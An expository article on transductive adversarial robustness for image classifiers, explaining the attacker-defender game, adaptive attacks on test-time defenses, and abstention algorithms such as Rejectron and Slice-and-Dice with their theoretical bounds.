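# Transductive adversarial robustness: defenses that learn from the inputs under attack, and attackers who plan for it

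## How a defender can learn from the inputs under attack

In transductive adversarial robustness, a topic in machine learning security, a defender learns from the inputs it has to classify before labeling them. An attacker may have altered these inputs to cause mistakes, and the defender does not know their correct labels. Most research on adversarial inputs instead assumes that the defender trains and deploys a model first, and that the attacker then looks for inputs on which the model fails.

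Suppose a service collects uploaded photographs during the day and sorts them into categories overnight. Some uploaders have changed pixel values in their pictures to get them misclassified. If the service uses a model it trained last month, those uploaders may have already tested their pictures on a copy of it. But the service can instead retrain on the day's batch before classifying it, using a model that did not exist when the attackers altered their pictures. It has been hard to establish how much protection this gives, if any.

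### Adversarial examples and robust accuracy

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a model misclassifies it. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) gives the usual recipe as a formula:

x† = argmax loss(θ; x′, y), over all x′ in B(x, ε)

Here x is the original input, y its correct label and θ the model's parameters. Training reduces the loss, which is large when the model favors a wrong label. B(x, ε) is the ball of radius ε around x, and the attacker picks the input in this ball with the highest loss.

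The ball is one example of a perturbation set, the set of all versions of an input that the attacker may substitute for it. A common perturbation set for images allows each pixel value to change by at most 8/255 of the full brightness range. For any perturbation set, *Transformation-Invariant Learning and Theoretical Guarantees for OOD Generalization* (2024) defines a classifier's robust risk, which amounts to the probability that the classifier gets at least one permitted version of a randomly drawn input wrong.

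Nobody can check every permitted version of a photograph, so evaluators search for one that the model misclassifies. The standard method, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts at a point in the perturbation set, takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss, pulls the result back into the set if the step has left it, and repeats this dozens of times. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in 2020, combines several attacks that need no tuning and has become the standard suite for models that do not change at test time. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022), Croce, Gowal and colleagues caution that AutoAttack was not designed for defenses that optimize while they classify.

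Robust accuracy is the share of attacked inputs that a model still classifies correctly, and it is always measured against a particular attack. If the attack misses an altered version of a picture that the model would misclassify, the picture wrongly counts as safe. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true figure, as Croce and colleagues point out, and a weak attack makes a defense look better than it is.

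The main remedy for fixed models is adversarial training, which perturbs the training inputs at every step to raise the current loss, then updates the parameters to lower the loss on the perturbed inputs. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks Learned by Transduction* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2021) reports its effect on a modest network for CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs in ten classes. With ordinary training, the network labeled 94.3% of clean test images correctly, but none after AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255. With adversarial training, it labeled 83.2% of clean images correctly and 44.3% under attack. Adversarial training therefore helps a great deal, but it lowers accuracy on clean images, and the network still mislabels more than half of the attacked images. Transductive defenders hope to reduce this shortfall.

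### Where the idea came from

The words inductive and transductive come from Vladimir Vapnik, one of the founders of statistical learning theory. In *Noninductive Methods of Inference* (2006), Vapnik recalls adopting them in the mid-1990s for two problems he had already distinguished in an earlier book. In inductive inference, the learner uses labeled examples to estimate a function that covers every possible input, then applies it to the inputs of interest. In transductive inference, the learner has the unlabeled test points from the start and needs to label only those points. Writers on adversarial robustness, including Chen and colleagues, usually trace the transductive approach to Vapnik's 1998 book *Statistical Learning Theory*.

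Unlabeled test points can help a learner focus its limited data on the values it needs to predict. *Transductive Inference for Estimating Values of Functions* points out that estimating a function means estimating its value at every point of a continuum, which is more than the task requires. In its experiments on Boston house prices, the transductive method improved as it received more unlabeled test points, while the size of the test set made no difference to ordinary regression. Vapnik reports a larger gain in text classification, where switching from inductive to transductive inference cut the error rate from 30% to 15%.

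A finite set of points also makes the theory easier, because one can count the finite number of ways a class of classifiers can label it. The VC dimension, d, is the standard measure of how rich the class is in this respect. *Complete Statistical Theory of Learning* (Vapnik, 2020) defines it as the largest number of points that the class can split in all 2^d possible ways. Straight lines in the plane have d = 3, because they can split the corners of a triangle in all eight ways but cannot split any four points in all sixteen. A class with a larger d generally needs more labeled examples before a theorem can guarantee anything about its errors.

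All of this assumes that training and test points come independently from the same distribution. Vapnik states this assumption explicitly, and an attacker deliberately violates it. The hostile pictures in the nightly batch still show where the attacker has moved them, but the attacker chose that information and may have chosen it to mislead the defender. The gains in predicting house prices and sorting text therefore do not automatically carry over to inputs under attack.

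Changing a model after deployment for security is a separate, newer idea. Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, argued that any fixed model is a "sitting duck", because an attacker who finds one mistake can repeat it indefinitely. In his example, a CIFAR-10 classifier with a 2% error rate makes its first mistake after about 50 unaltered test images, on average. An attacker who may submit 10,000 images then sends that same image 9,950 more times, which raises the error rate to about 99.5%. Better training is a poor defense, because the classifier would need a natural error rate of roughly one in ten thousand to keep its error rate under this attack down to 5%. Answering at random from a fixed distribution also fails, because the attacker can look for an input that the model gets wrong more than half the time and repeat it.

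Goodfellow proposed a dynamic model, which keeps changing while it is in use. In his toy version, the classifier memorizes every input and abstains (declines to classify) if it sees the same input again, so an attacker gains nothing by repeating a successful input. He also explained how to beat this defense. An attacker with a full copy of the system can search offline for 10,000 different inputs that it misclassifies and submit each one once, for an error rate of 100%. He hoped for a situation he called "white fading to black box", in which the attacker knows the whole model at one moment and then loses track of it because its updates are too unpredictable.

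### The game in one round

A transductive defense updates its model using the inputs it is about to classify. To evaluate such a defense, one must specify the order in which the attacker and defender act and what each knows. Chen and colleagues do this by defining a game between the two. *Towards Adversarial Robustness via Transductive Learning* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2021), an earlier paper from the same group, describes the same game with an explicit referee.

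1. Both sides know the perturbation set. A labeled training set D and a labeled test batch V come independently from the same distribution, and both are clean.
2. The defender may train a base model F on D.
3. The attacker receives V with its labels, and also knows D, F and the defender's updating rule, Γ. For each pair (x, y) in V, the attacker substitutes a permitted version x′ and leaves the label y as it was. The result is V′. Without its labels it is U′, and the attacker sends U′ to the defender.
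4. The defender computes the updated model Γ(F, D, U′).
5. The referee, who holds the true labels, scores the updated model on U′ and on nothing else.

In the photograph service, D is the labeled archive, F is last month's model, V is tonight's uploads as they would have looked without tampering, and U′ is the uploads that actually arrive. Γ is whatever procedure the service runs overnight. If Γ returns F unchanged, the game is the ordinary inductive one.

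The attacker has the clean pictures and their true labels, while the defender has neither and its only advantage is moving last. Scoring only on U′ is a concession to the defender, though a natural one, since the updated model doesn't have to be accurate on other inputs and the service may discard it soon afterward. Robust accuracy measured in this game describes the procedure Γ rather than any single model, because a different batch would have produced a different model with a different score.

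The attacker's aim, in symbols, is to

maximize L(Γ(F, D, U′), V′) over all V′ in N(V), where U′ is V′ without its labels.

N(V) is the set of all batches the attacker can make from V by permitted substitutions, and L measures the attacker's success, for example as the share of V′ that the updated model gets wrong. In this expression, U′ is both the data the defender trains on and the data the referee tests on.

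In the inductive case, the attacker maximizes L(F, V′). F does not depend on V′, and L is an average over images, so the problem splits into a separate search for each image. PGD can run each search in seconds. In the transductive case, changing one image alters the training data, which changes the updated model and can therefore change the label of every other image in the batch.

Suppose the attacker perturbs tonight's uploads until last month's model misfiles all of them. The service retrains on these pictures, and the new model gets some of them right. An attacker who foresees this can run Γ in advance and perturb the pictures against the new model instead. But that changes the batch, and Γ would produce yet another model from it. According to Chen and colleagues, it is easy to find a batch that defeats a model trained on some other batch, but much harder to find one that defeats the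 model trained on that same batch. This is a bilevel optimization problem, meaning that one optimization depends on the outcome of another. A gradient method applied directly would have to differentiate through the defender's entire training run.

Attackers can respond to this in two ways. In a transfer attack, they compute perturbations against a model they have, such as F, and hope that these still work on the updated model. In an adaptive attack, they explicitly use what they know about Γ. A defense that has survived only transfer attacks from F has not been tested against an attacker who plans for the retraining.

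A defender who moves last can always keep F, so the best possible updating rule does at least as well as the best fixed model. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) show in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* that it sometimes does strictly better. Under cryptographic assumptions, they construct tasks on which a defender who computes again after receiving the batch withstands attackers who would defeat any fixed model that the same training budget could yield. Their tasks are generative, with many valid answers to each input, so the theorem does not establish the same advantage for a service that assigns one label per photograph. Results about the best possible updating rule also don't guarantee that a particular rule Γ will help. Γ has no true labels for U′, and a badly chosen Γ can leave the service worse off than if it had kept F.

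The same framework also covers attackers who can change an input by any amount. If the perturbation set contains every possible input and the defender may abstain, the game is the one that Goldwasser and colleagues analyzed in 2020.

### Rules that shift the advantage

The attacker knows everything about Γ except its private randomness, which is the set of random choices the defender makes after the attacker has moved. Training a neural network involves many such choices, including the starting values of the weights, and adversarial training adds random starting points for its perturbations. The attacker can run Γ any number of times, but every run gives a slightly different model, and none of them is the model that will classify the batch. The attacker therefore needs a batch that defeats most of the models Γ might produce, rather than a single sampled model.

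Randomized smoothing shows how much a defense can depend on hidden randomness. The defender adds random noise to an input many times, classifies each noisy copy and reports the label that wins the vote, without learning anything from the test inputs. As Chen and colleagues note in the earlier paper, if the number of noisy copies is small, an attacker can easily defeat the vote for any fixed set of noises, so the defender depends on keeping the draw hidden. A retraining defense might also get its robust accuracy from hidden randomness. Fresh random weights could protect it even if the retraining ignored the batch. Croce and colleagues, who also withhold the state of the random number generator from their attacker, sometimes fix the random seed to test whether a defense works through its optimization or through its randomness.

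The photograph service runs every night. If it starts each night from the same base model and stores nothing, the attacker repeats the one-round game. DENT, a defense by Wang and colleagues that tunes a few parameters of a trained network to each batch, resets in this way. Runtime masking and cleansing (RMC), by Wu and colleagues, is stateful and starts each round from the model left by the previous one. Chen and colleagues call the game against a stateful defense state-leaking if the attacker can inspect the stored inputs and intermediate models, and non-leaking otherwise. The original base model is public in both versions, but in the non-leaking game the attacker cannot reconstruct the hidden state by simulation because it depends on private randomness. Wu and colleagues had tried an attack that requires leaked state, running PGD in each round against the model from the round before. Chen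 and colleagues ran their experiments without leaks, which is the harder setting for an attacker.

The attacker may also be able to control the order of the inputs. In a naturally ordered game, the attacker must pass on each batch in the sequence it arrives. In an adversarially ordered game, the attacker first pools a large stock of inputs and then chooses which ones to batch together. Chen and colleagues note that all previous work had assumed the natural order, which favors the defender, and they mostly do the same. They did try a crude reordering against DENT, in which they perturbed up to 256 images, sorted them by label, and sent them in batches of 128. Robust accuracy fell below that of the base model without adaptation. This is probably because DENT's training objective rewards predictions that are spread evenly over the classes within a batch. With ten classes in label order, each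 batch contains only about half of them, so the objective pulls the model toward classes missing from the batch. For the photograph service, the risk from reordering depends on whether an uploader can choose the night on which a picture goes in, and on how many accounts one person can run.

Even with reordering, the attacker cannot do everything that Goodfellow worried about. The inputs in V are drawn independently, and the attacker may only change each one within its own perturbation set, so it cannot find one image that the model happens to misclassify and send it 9,950 times. A high score in the game therefore does not show that a defense can withstand repetition.

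Threat models also differ in how much of the batch the attacker controls. For defenses that compute on a whole batch, Croce and colleagues allow for an attacker who influences a single image as well as one who influences all of them. The one-round game assumes the attacker controls every image. This assumption is cautious, and perhaps too pessimistic for a service with thousands of honest users, whose images would also shape the updated model.

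### Learning from an input and cleaning it

Many defenses act at test time without learning from the inputs in the sense meant here. Croce and colleagues distinguish input purification, which alters the input and then feeds it to a static model, from model adaptation, which alters the model's parameters or internal state. Purification often relies on a generative model. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Feature Pattern Consistency Constraint* (2024) describes versions in which a diffusion model removes the perturbation from an image before classification.

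The formal game allows both, since it doesn't restrict what Γ does. Γ could just add a cleaning step to F. Chen and colleagues still don't classify such defenses as transductive, because they don't train a model on the test inputs. In the photograph service, a purifier would clean each upload and pass it to last month's model, which would be the same whatever the rest of the batch contained.

The difference between cleaning the inputs and retraining the model matters a great deal to an attacker. Cleaning steps often have no usable gradient, which stops a naive PGD attack. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues got around this with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the real cleaning step forward but replaces it with a smooth stand-in when computing gradients. BPDA defeated most of the early cleaning defenses. The stand-in is often the identity function, a reasonable approximation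 when the cleaned photograph looks much like the original. An attacker can't use the identity function in place of retraining, because retraining takes in a batch of pictures and outputs a set of network weights.

The boundary is less clear in practice than in the definitions. RMC receives one input at a time rather than a batch, but it retrains the network on the stored training examples closest to that input, and Chen and colleagues count it as transductive. They also count DENT, although it changes only the scale and shift parameters in the network's normalization layers.

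## Guarantees against arbitrary inputs when the defender may abstain

An attacker who wants to get a picture past a filter has no particular reason to keep the changes small. Spammers who post explicit images, for example, lay a large, obvious colored rectangle over the picture. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argued in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that most papers on defenses study toy games unrelated to any specific security concern. They also found it unclear why small perturbations pose a different problem from hostile inputs that have no clean original. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) dropped the perturbation set in *Beyond Perturbations*, letting the attacker replace any number of inputs in the batch with anything at all. They proved that the defender can still keep its errors low if it may abstain and sees the whole batch before deciding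 where to abstain.

Without a perturbation set, an altered input doesn't necessarily keep its original label. Its correct label is the one that the true labeling rule, f, gives it. If an attacker replaces a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, the correct label becomes "dog."

### Why the defender needs both abstention and the batch

Some inputs lie so far from the training data that the defender can only guess. For example, lung scans taken before 2019 include no cases of COVID-19, so a system trained on them has no data that determines the right answer for a scan that shows the disease. *Learning When to Stop* (2026), a paper on imitation learning, concludes that a guarantee against arbitrary changes in the inputs must either assume some structure or leave some inputs unanswered. Goldwasser and colleagues take the second option. Their defender uses a selective classifier, which consists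 of an ordinary classifier h and a set S of inputs. It answers h(x) when x is in S and abstains otherwise.

Abstention alone does not stop the repetition attack that Goodfellow described. If the defender fixes S before the attack and h makes a mistake on even one input in S, the attacker can fill the batch with copies of that input, changing a pixel in each if the defender filters out exact copies. The defender has to look at the batch to notice the repetition.

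Goldwasser and colleagues illustrate this with a simple learning problem. The inputs are numbers, and the true rule labels a number positive if it lies in some unknown interval and negative otherwise.

If the training data include numbers labeled positive, the defender doesn't need to study the batch. Every number between the smallest and largest positive examples must be positive, and every number beyond the nearest negative example on either side must be negative. That leaves two uncertain gaps at the edges of the interval, and a defender who abstains there makes no errors. The defender also abstains on few clean inputs, because gaps that contain no training examples are unlikely to contain many clean test inputs.

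The harder case is a training set with only negative examples. The unknown interval could then lie in any gap between neighboring examples, or beyond the outermost ones. A defender that abstains wherever the training data leave the label open would therefore never answer on a new number. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, warn that this rule can make the defender abstain on the whole test set even without an attack.

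Counting the received inputs in each gap works better. The defender picks a threshold k, abstains in any gap that holds more than k received inputs, and answers "negative" everywhere else. The positive interval lies in one gap, so the defender makes at most k errors. With 10,000 training numbers and 10,000 clean test numbers, a typical gap holds about one test number, and a gap with more than 50 would be extremely rare, so the defender can set k = 50. An attacker who has found one positive number can then get up to 50 copies of it misclassified. If the attacker sends 5,000 copies, the gap exceeds the threshold and the defender abstains on all of them.

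### Rejectron, step by step

Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, extends this counting argument to any class of two-label classifiers with a finite VC dimension. It needs n labeled training examples, n received inputs, a tolerance ε and an empirical risk minimizer (ERM). Given any set of labeled examples, the ERM returns a classifier in the class that makes the fewest errors on them.

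1. Fit h to the training data. This can happen before the attacker moves. To begin with, S contains every possible input.
2. Look for a rival classifier c that agrees with h on all the training data but disagrees with h on as many received inputs in S as possible.
3. If they disagree on no more than a share ε of the batch, stop. Answer with h on S and abstain elsewhere.
4. Otherwise, remove from S every input on which c and h disagree, and go back to step 2.

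The rival fits the training data as well as h does. If the two give different answers on a large part of the batch, the defender can't tell which is right, and answering would risk too many errors. When all the training numbers on the line are labeled negative and h answers "negative" everywhere, the best rival is an interval around the inputs in the most crowded gap. Rejectron then removes the inputs in one crowded gap after another from S, much as the counting defender would. Each round removes more than a share ε of the batch from S, so there can be at most 1/ε rounds.

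The defender can carry out step 2 with a single call to the error minimizer. It builds an artificial data set that contains n + 1 copies of each training example with its usual label, and one copy of each received input still in S with the *opposite* of h's label. On this data set, a classifier makes n + 1 errors for each training example on which it disagrees with h, and one error for each received input on which it agrees with h. Since there are at most n received inputs, getting even one training example wrong adds more errors than disagreeing with h on more received inputs could remove. The classifier with the fewest errors is therefore the rival needed in step 2. If the minimizer accepts weighted examples, the defender can use weights instead of copies.

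Goldwasser and colleagues explain why a simpler defense can fail. That defense would train one classifier to tell received inputs from training inputs, then abstain on whatever it classifies as new. Suppose the class consists of straight-line boundaries and the attacker has packed a dense cluster of inputs close to the training data. The defense misses the cluster if no straight line separates it from the training points. Rejectron can still find the cluster, because two straight lines that both fit the training labels can label it differently.

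### The theorem and its proof

Fix the class, with VC dimension d, the true rule f in that class, and the distribution of clean inputs. Draw n training examples and a clean batch U of n inputs. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over this draw, *every* batch U′ that an attacker could send satisfies both of these bounds when the defender runs Rejectron with tolerance ε*:

share of U′ that the defender answers wrongly ≤ ε*

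share of U on which the resulting classifier abstains ≤ ε*

where ε* = sqrt((2d/n) log2(2n)) + (1/n) log2(1/δ).

In this theorem, a single good draw protects against every batch at once. The attacker may therefore choose the batch after seeing the training set, the clean batch, f, h and the defender's code, and may have unlimited computing power. A weaker theorem might show only that any attack fixed in advance fails on most draws. An attacker who saw the draw could then choose an attack that works on it.

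Rejectron is also deterministic if the error minimizer is, so the attacker can run it on as many candidate batches as it likes and learn exactly where the defender would abstain on each. The bounds still hold because they cover every batch the attacker could choose. The defender therefore doesn't need private randomness, unlike a defense that retrains a network from hidden random weights.

The error bound follows from the fact that the true rule f is a possible rival, since it is in the class and agrees with h on all the training data. If h's errors within S made up more than a share ε of the batch, f would disagree with h on all those inputs. Rejectron would then have found f, or a rival with even more disagreements, and could not have stopped. This argument doesn't use probability, so the error bound holds for every draw.

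The bound on abstentions does depend on the draw. Rejectron never abstains on a training input, because every rival it picks agrees with h on all of them. The clean batch comes from the same distribution as the training inputs, so we can treat the two as 2n inputs drawn together and then split at random into a training half and a clean half. Rejectron can end up with a particular S that leaves out r of the 2n inputs only if all r land in the clean half. The probability of this is at most 2^−r, the chance that r coin tosses all come up heads.

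The attacker influences which S comes out, so the proof must cover every possible S. On 2n given inputs, a class of VC dimension d can produce at most (2n)^d different labelings. S depends on h and at most 1/ε rivals, which leaves no more than (2n)^(2d/ε) possibilities. Multiplying this number by 2^−r and setting the result equal to δ gives

share of U on which the classifier abstains ≤ (1/n) × ((2d/ε) log2(2n) + log2(1/δ)).

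A smaller tolerance ε means fewer errors but more abstentions on clean inputs. The value ε* balances the two.

Intervals on a line have d = 2. With δ = 0.05 and n = 10,000, ε* is about 7.6%, so the defender gives at most 760 wrong answers and abstains on at most 760 of the clean inputs. With n = 1,000,000, ε* falls to about 0.9%. If the defender with 10,000 examples requires an error rate of 1%, the bound on abstentions rises to 57%. These are worst-case figures for any class with d = 2, and the direct argument about crowded gaps gave much tighter bounds.

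The attacker can also add examples to the training data, as long as their labels are correct and the defender increases the number of copies in the artificial data set accordingly. Such examples only rule out some of the rivals.

### Abstentions on altered inputs

The theorem does not limit abstentions on inputs the attacker has altered. Suppose, unrealistically, that a class with d = 2 could classify the uploads to the photograph service, and that attackers have changed 3,000 of tonight's 10,000. The service mislabels at most 760 pictures and abstains on at most 760 of the 7,000 unaltered ones, but it may abstain on any number of the 3,000 altered ones. If the attackers change all 10,000, even by one pixel each, the theorem allows the service to abstain on every picture.

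No algorithm could avoid this entirely, since some altered inputs are unpredictable. But in the one-round game the attacker controls every image, so robust accuracy could be zero without contradicting the theorem. Kalai and Kanade say that their related algorithms are not robust to small perturbations, though the algorithms may abstain on perturbed inputs instead of misclassifying them.

The bound also limits the error rate over the whole batch. If the service abstains on 9,000 of 10,000 pictures and gets 760 of the rest wrong, its error rate by this measure is 7.6%, although 76% of its answers are wrong.

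How much harm an abstention does depends on what happens next. The service could send the picture to a human reviewer, and a filter that has to respond immediately could run Rejectron once a day and have people check the flagged images afterward. Goldwasser and colleagues warn against using the method to make up for unrepresentative training data. Commercial systems that predicted gender from photographs did badly on dark-skinned faces, probably because they were trained mostly on light-skinned ones, and a system that abstained on those faces would still treat the same people worse.

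### PQ learning

Goldwasser and colleagues also analyze what happens when the defender keeps the selective classifier and uses it on later inputs. They call this PQ learning, after the training distribution P and the test distribution Q. The learner gets n labeled examples from P and n unlabeled ones from Q, and Q may be anything. With probability at least 1 − δ, its selective classifier must satisfy

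(probability of abstaining on an input from P) + (probability of answering an input from Q wrongly) ≤ ε.

The guarantee limits abstentions on P, even though the classifier will face inputs from Q, because no fixed limit under Q is possible. If Q has nothing in common with P, the learner may have to abstain on all of it. When the distributions overlap, the limit on P also limits abstentions on Q, since the abstention rate on Q exceeds the rate on P by at most the total variation distance between them. This distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap.

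This can be far too pessimistic. Suppose a mushroom classifier is trained on 100 equally common species and tested on ten equally common ones, nine familiar and one new. The total variation distance is 0.91, mostly because each of the nine familiar species is ten times as common as in training. Yet a classifier that never abstains on familiar species will abstain on at most 10% of the test inputs, the share that comes from the new species.

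Rejectron is a PQ learner, but the constants in its bounds are somewhat larger than those in the theorem for a single batch. For d = 2, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, its error rate on Q is at most about 26%, and it abstains on at most about 13% of P.

The attacker is weaker in this setting because it chooses Q knowing f, P and the learning algorithm, but not the trained classifier. In NeurIPS's reviews of *Beyond Perturbations* (2020), one reviewer objected that an attacker who can inspect h could presumably also inspect S and look for mistakes inside it, which would restart the usual arms race. The theorem still holds for a single batch, because the defender computes S after the attacker has committed to the inputs, but the objection is fair when S is reused. An attacker who has studied yesterday's S can find one misclassified input in it and send that input all day, so the photograph service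 would have to run Rejectron again every night.

### How much better any algorithm could do

When training and test inputs come from the same distribution, an ordinary classifier's error shrinks roughly in proportion to d/n. Rejectron's error bound shrinks more slowly, with the square root of d/n, up to a logarithmic factor. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some classes no PQ learner can improve on this square-root rate.

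In their construction with n = 10,000 and d = 2, the inputs are whole numbers, and the true rule labels exactly two of them positive. Training numbers are drawn uniformly from 1 to 80,000 (P), and test numbers uniformly from 1 to 400 (Q), a range that includes both positives. About 350 of the 400 numbers never appear in the training data, usually including both positives, and the defender can't tell them apart. If it abstains on all 350, it abstains on about 0.4% of P. If it calls them all negative, it is usually wrong on two numbers in 400, or 0.5% of Q. If it calls them all positive, it is wrong on nearly 90% of Q. More test inputs wouldn't help, because even knowing Q completely wouldn't show the defender which numbers are positive. The unavoidable loss of roughly 0.4% is far below the losses that Rejectron's guarantees allow for the same n and d, so the theory leaves room for better constants.

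For a single batch, the corresponding limit is of order sqrt(d/min(m, n)), where m is the size of the batch and n the size of the training set. A large training set therefore can't make up for a small batch. Chen and colleagues used batches of 128 in their reordering attack on DENT. With a batch of that size and 128 training examples, ε* is already 53% for d = 2.

Kalai and Kanade get back to the faster rate by changing what counts as success. They charge the defender 1 for each error and a fixed amount α for each abstention. Their algorithm considers every classifier in the class that fits the training data and abstains so as to minimize the worst bill that any of them could produce if it were the true rule. With high probability, the average cost per input is at most

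α × (share of inputs the attacker altered) + (1/n) × (2d log2(2n) + log2(1/δ)).

For d = 2, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the second term is about 0.6%, compared with 7.6% for Rejectron. This is consistent with the lower bounds, which count abstentions on the original clean inputs, including ones the attacker has replaced and the defender never receives. Kalai and Kanade penalize only abstentions on inputs the defender receives.

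### When no classifier in the class is perfect

So far we have assumed that the true rule f belongs to the class. In the more realistic "agnostic" setting, even the best classifier in the class makes some errors. Goldwasser and colleagues assume that some classifier in the class has an error rate of at most η on both the training and the test distribution, and that the defender knows η. Without an attacker, enough data would bring the defender's error rate down to about η. With an arbitrary test distribution, no defender can guarantee a combined rate of errors and abstentions below sqrt(η/8), even with unlimited data.

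Suppose η = 1%, and the class consists of rules that label exactly one whole number positive. Fourteen numbers each make up 0.5% of the training distribution, and a fifteenth makes up the rest. All the training labels are negative. At test time the fourteen numbers are equally common, and one of them is positive, so its training label was wrong. The defender cannot tell which one. If it abstains on all fourteen, it abstains on 7% of the training distribution. If it calls them all negative, it gets one test input in fourteen wrong, which is also about 7%, although the same mistake affects only 0.5% of the training distribution.

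Rejectron can work in this setting if the defender penalizes disagreement on the training data less heavily, but the guarantees are then weak. With η = 1% on both distributions and unlimited data, they allow an error rate of about 30% and abstention on about 57% of the training distribution.

Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, state the limit as a trade-off between abstention and error. Let λ be the lowest combined error that any one classifier in the class achieves on the two distributions. A defender that abstains on at most a share r of the training distribution can't guarantee an error rate below the order of λ/r, however much data and computing time it has. Random errors in the training labels do less harm, provided each label is more likely to be right than wrong, because the defender can first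 use additional examples to correct them. The number of additional examples it needs grows with the square of n.

### URejectron and the handwritten letters

URejectron is a variant that chooses S without using labels. Rejectron compares rivals with h, but URejectron searches for any two classifiers in the class that agree on all the training inputs and disagree on many received ones, and it abstains where they disagree. It satisfies the same bound ε* as Rejectron. Because it doesn't use labels, the defender can combine it with a separately trained classifier and apply it to problems with more than two categories. But it needs a stronger error minimizer, one that can search over pairs of classifiers, and it may abstain unnecessarily, since two classifiers can disagree about an input even when the training labels would have ruled one of them out.

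Goldwasser and colleagues tried the idea on EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters. They trained classifiers on 56,000 examples of eight lowercase letters (a, d, e, h, l, n, r and t). A random forest, which combines many decision trees, misclassified 3.6% of ordinary test letters, and a small neural network misclassified 1.3%. They then built two test sets of 48,000 images each, half of them ordinary lowercase letters. The other half of the adversarial set contained 3,000 copies of one misclassified image of each letter, each copy with one pixel changed by at most 4 brightness levels out of 256. The other half of the natural set contained capital letters.

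Goldwasser and colleagues compared their method with SelectiveNet, a neural network that learns to abstain without using the test batch. SelectiveNet abstained on 21% of the ordinary letters and had an error rate of 0.02% on the rest. It also did well on the capitals, abstaining on 46% of that test set and making errors on 0.81%. On the adversarial set, it abstained on only 24%, and its reported error rate was 76.78%. That figure presumably refers to the altered images alone, since the other half of the set was letters that SelectiveNet almost always got right. At a suitable setting, their own method achieved low error and few abstentions on ordinary letters in both tests.

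The experiment confirms the argument about repetition, but it hardly tests URejectron. The version used has only one round, and instead of searching for disagreeing pairs, it trains a single classifier to tell training images from test images, a shortcut that the paper's own analysis shows is insufficient in general. The reviewer who had objected to the threat model called this version a baseline and pointed out that thousands of near-copies of eight images are very easy to spot. The reviewer suggested blending pairs of misclassified images as a harder test, and still wanted an evaluation of the actual algorithm after reading the response. Versions of URejectron with deep networks later failed other researchers' tests.

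### Why the bound is empty for large neural networks

The main theorem assumes that the clean training and test inputs come from one distribution, that the true rule belongs to the class, and that the rule stays the same between training and testing. The last assumption holds when the label depends only on the input, but not if, for example, the law changes and an image that was legal last month is now illegal. The bound also needs d to be small compared with n. Once d reaches n/(2 log2(2n)), ε* exceeds 100% and the bound guarantees nothing. This threshold is d = 350 for 10,000 examples and about 24,000 for a million.

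Large neural networks have a VC dimension far beyond this. They can fit tens of thousands of training images even with randomly assigned labels, and a class that can fit every possible labeling of n images has, by definition, a VC dimension of at least n.

Rejectron itself fails if the class of networks is rich enough to label the training images and the received images in any combination, so a tighter proof would not help. Some network in the class then agrees with h on every training image and disagrees with it on every received image. An exact error minimizer would find such a network in the first round, and the defender would abstain on the entire batch, even if nobody had attacked it.

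In practice, nobody has an exact minimizer for such networks. Exact minimization is NP-hard even for some very simple classes, which has led to a search for faster algorithms. *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (2026) studies a different setting, in which inputs arrive one at a time. A defender can still run the procedure with ordinary network training in place of the minimizer. Kalai and Kanade note that such substitutions have often proved useful, but without theoretical guarantees. Where this defender abstains depends on which rival network the training finds, and that rival may agree with h on exactly the inputs that both get wrong.

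## Efficient algorithms and inputs that arrive one at a time

Rejectron is only as fast as its error minimizer, and minimizing errors can be hard even for halfspaces, which label an input by which side of a flat boundary it lies on (a line in the plane, a hyperplane in higher dimensions). When some halfspace fits all the labels, linear programming finds one quickly. But Rejectron labels the received inputs with the opposite of h's answers, and usually no halfspace fits the resulting mixture. Finding the halfspace with the fewest errors on arbitrarily labeled data is NP-hard. Klivans and colleagues note that Rejectron needs an exact minimizer even when the training inputs follow a simple distribution such as a Gaussian.

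Later work looks for polynomial-time algorithms, whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

### Replacing the error minimizer

Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, showed that a weaker tool, a positive reliable learner, is enough. It takes examples whose labels may be wrong and returns a classifier that almost never labels a negative example positive. The classifier must also catch nearly as many positive examples as the best classifier in the class that makes no false positives. Their algorithm, Slice-and-Dice, uses this learner as follows.

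1. Train an ordinary classifier c on the training data, and separate the inputs that c labels negative from those it labels positive.
2. On the negative side, mix training examples, with their correct labels, and received inputs, all labeled positive.
3. Run the reliable learner on the mixture, and abstain wherever its classifier answers "positive."
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 on the received inputs that remain, until few are left or the learner finds few more to remove.
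5. Do the same on the positive side with the labels reversed.

On the negative side, c is wrong about a received input only if the true rule f labels it positive. In the mixture, f makes no false positives, because the training labels are correct and every received input carries the label "positive." So as long as f labels many of the remaining received inputs positive, the reliable learner must find a classifier that removes a sizable share of them. Because that classifier makes almost no false positives, the defender rarely abstains on inputs from the training distribution. For a tolerance ε, each side takes at most (2/ε) ln(1/ε) rounds, or about 46 for ε = 10%.

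The split in step 1 fixes a flaw in the simple defense, which trains one classifier to tell received inputs from training inputs. For example, inputs might lie on a clock face where every boundary must be a line through the center. The training inputs are at 12 and 6 o'clock, and the batch also contains inputs at 3 and 9. The training labels don't determine the labels at 3 and 9, so the defender should abstain on both. But no single line can separate these two inputs from the training inputs, because any line through the center puts 3 and 9 on opposite sides. After the split, each side holds one training input and one new input, which a line through the center can separate.

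Kalai and Kanade also proved the converse, that any efficient PQ learner gives an efficient reliable learner. The reliable learner gives the PQ learner the negative examples as training data and the positive examples as received inputs, then answers "positive" wherever the PQ learner abstains or answers "positive". The two problems are therefore equally hard, up to polynomial factors.

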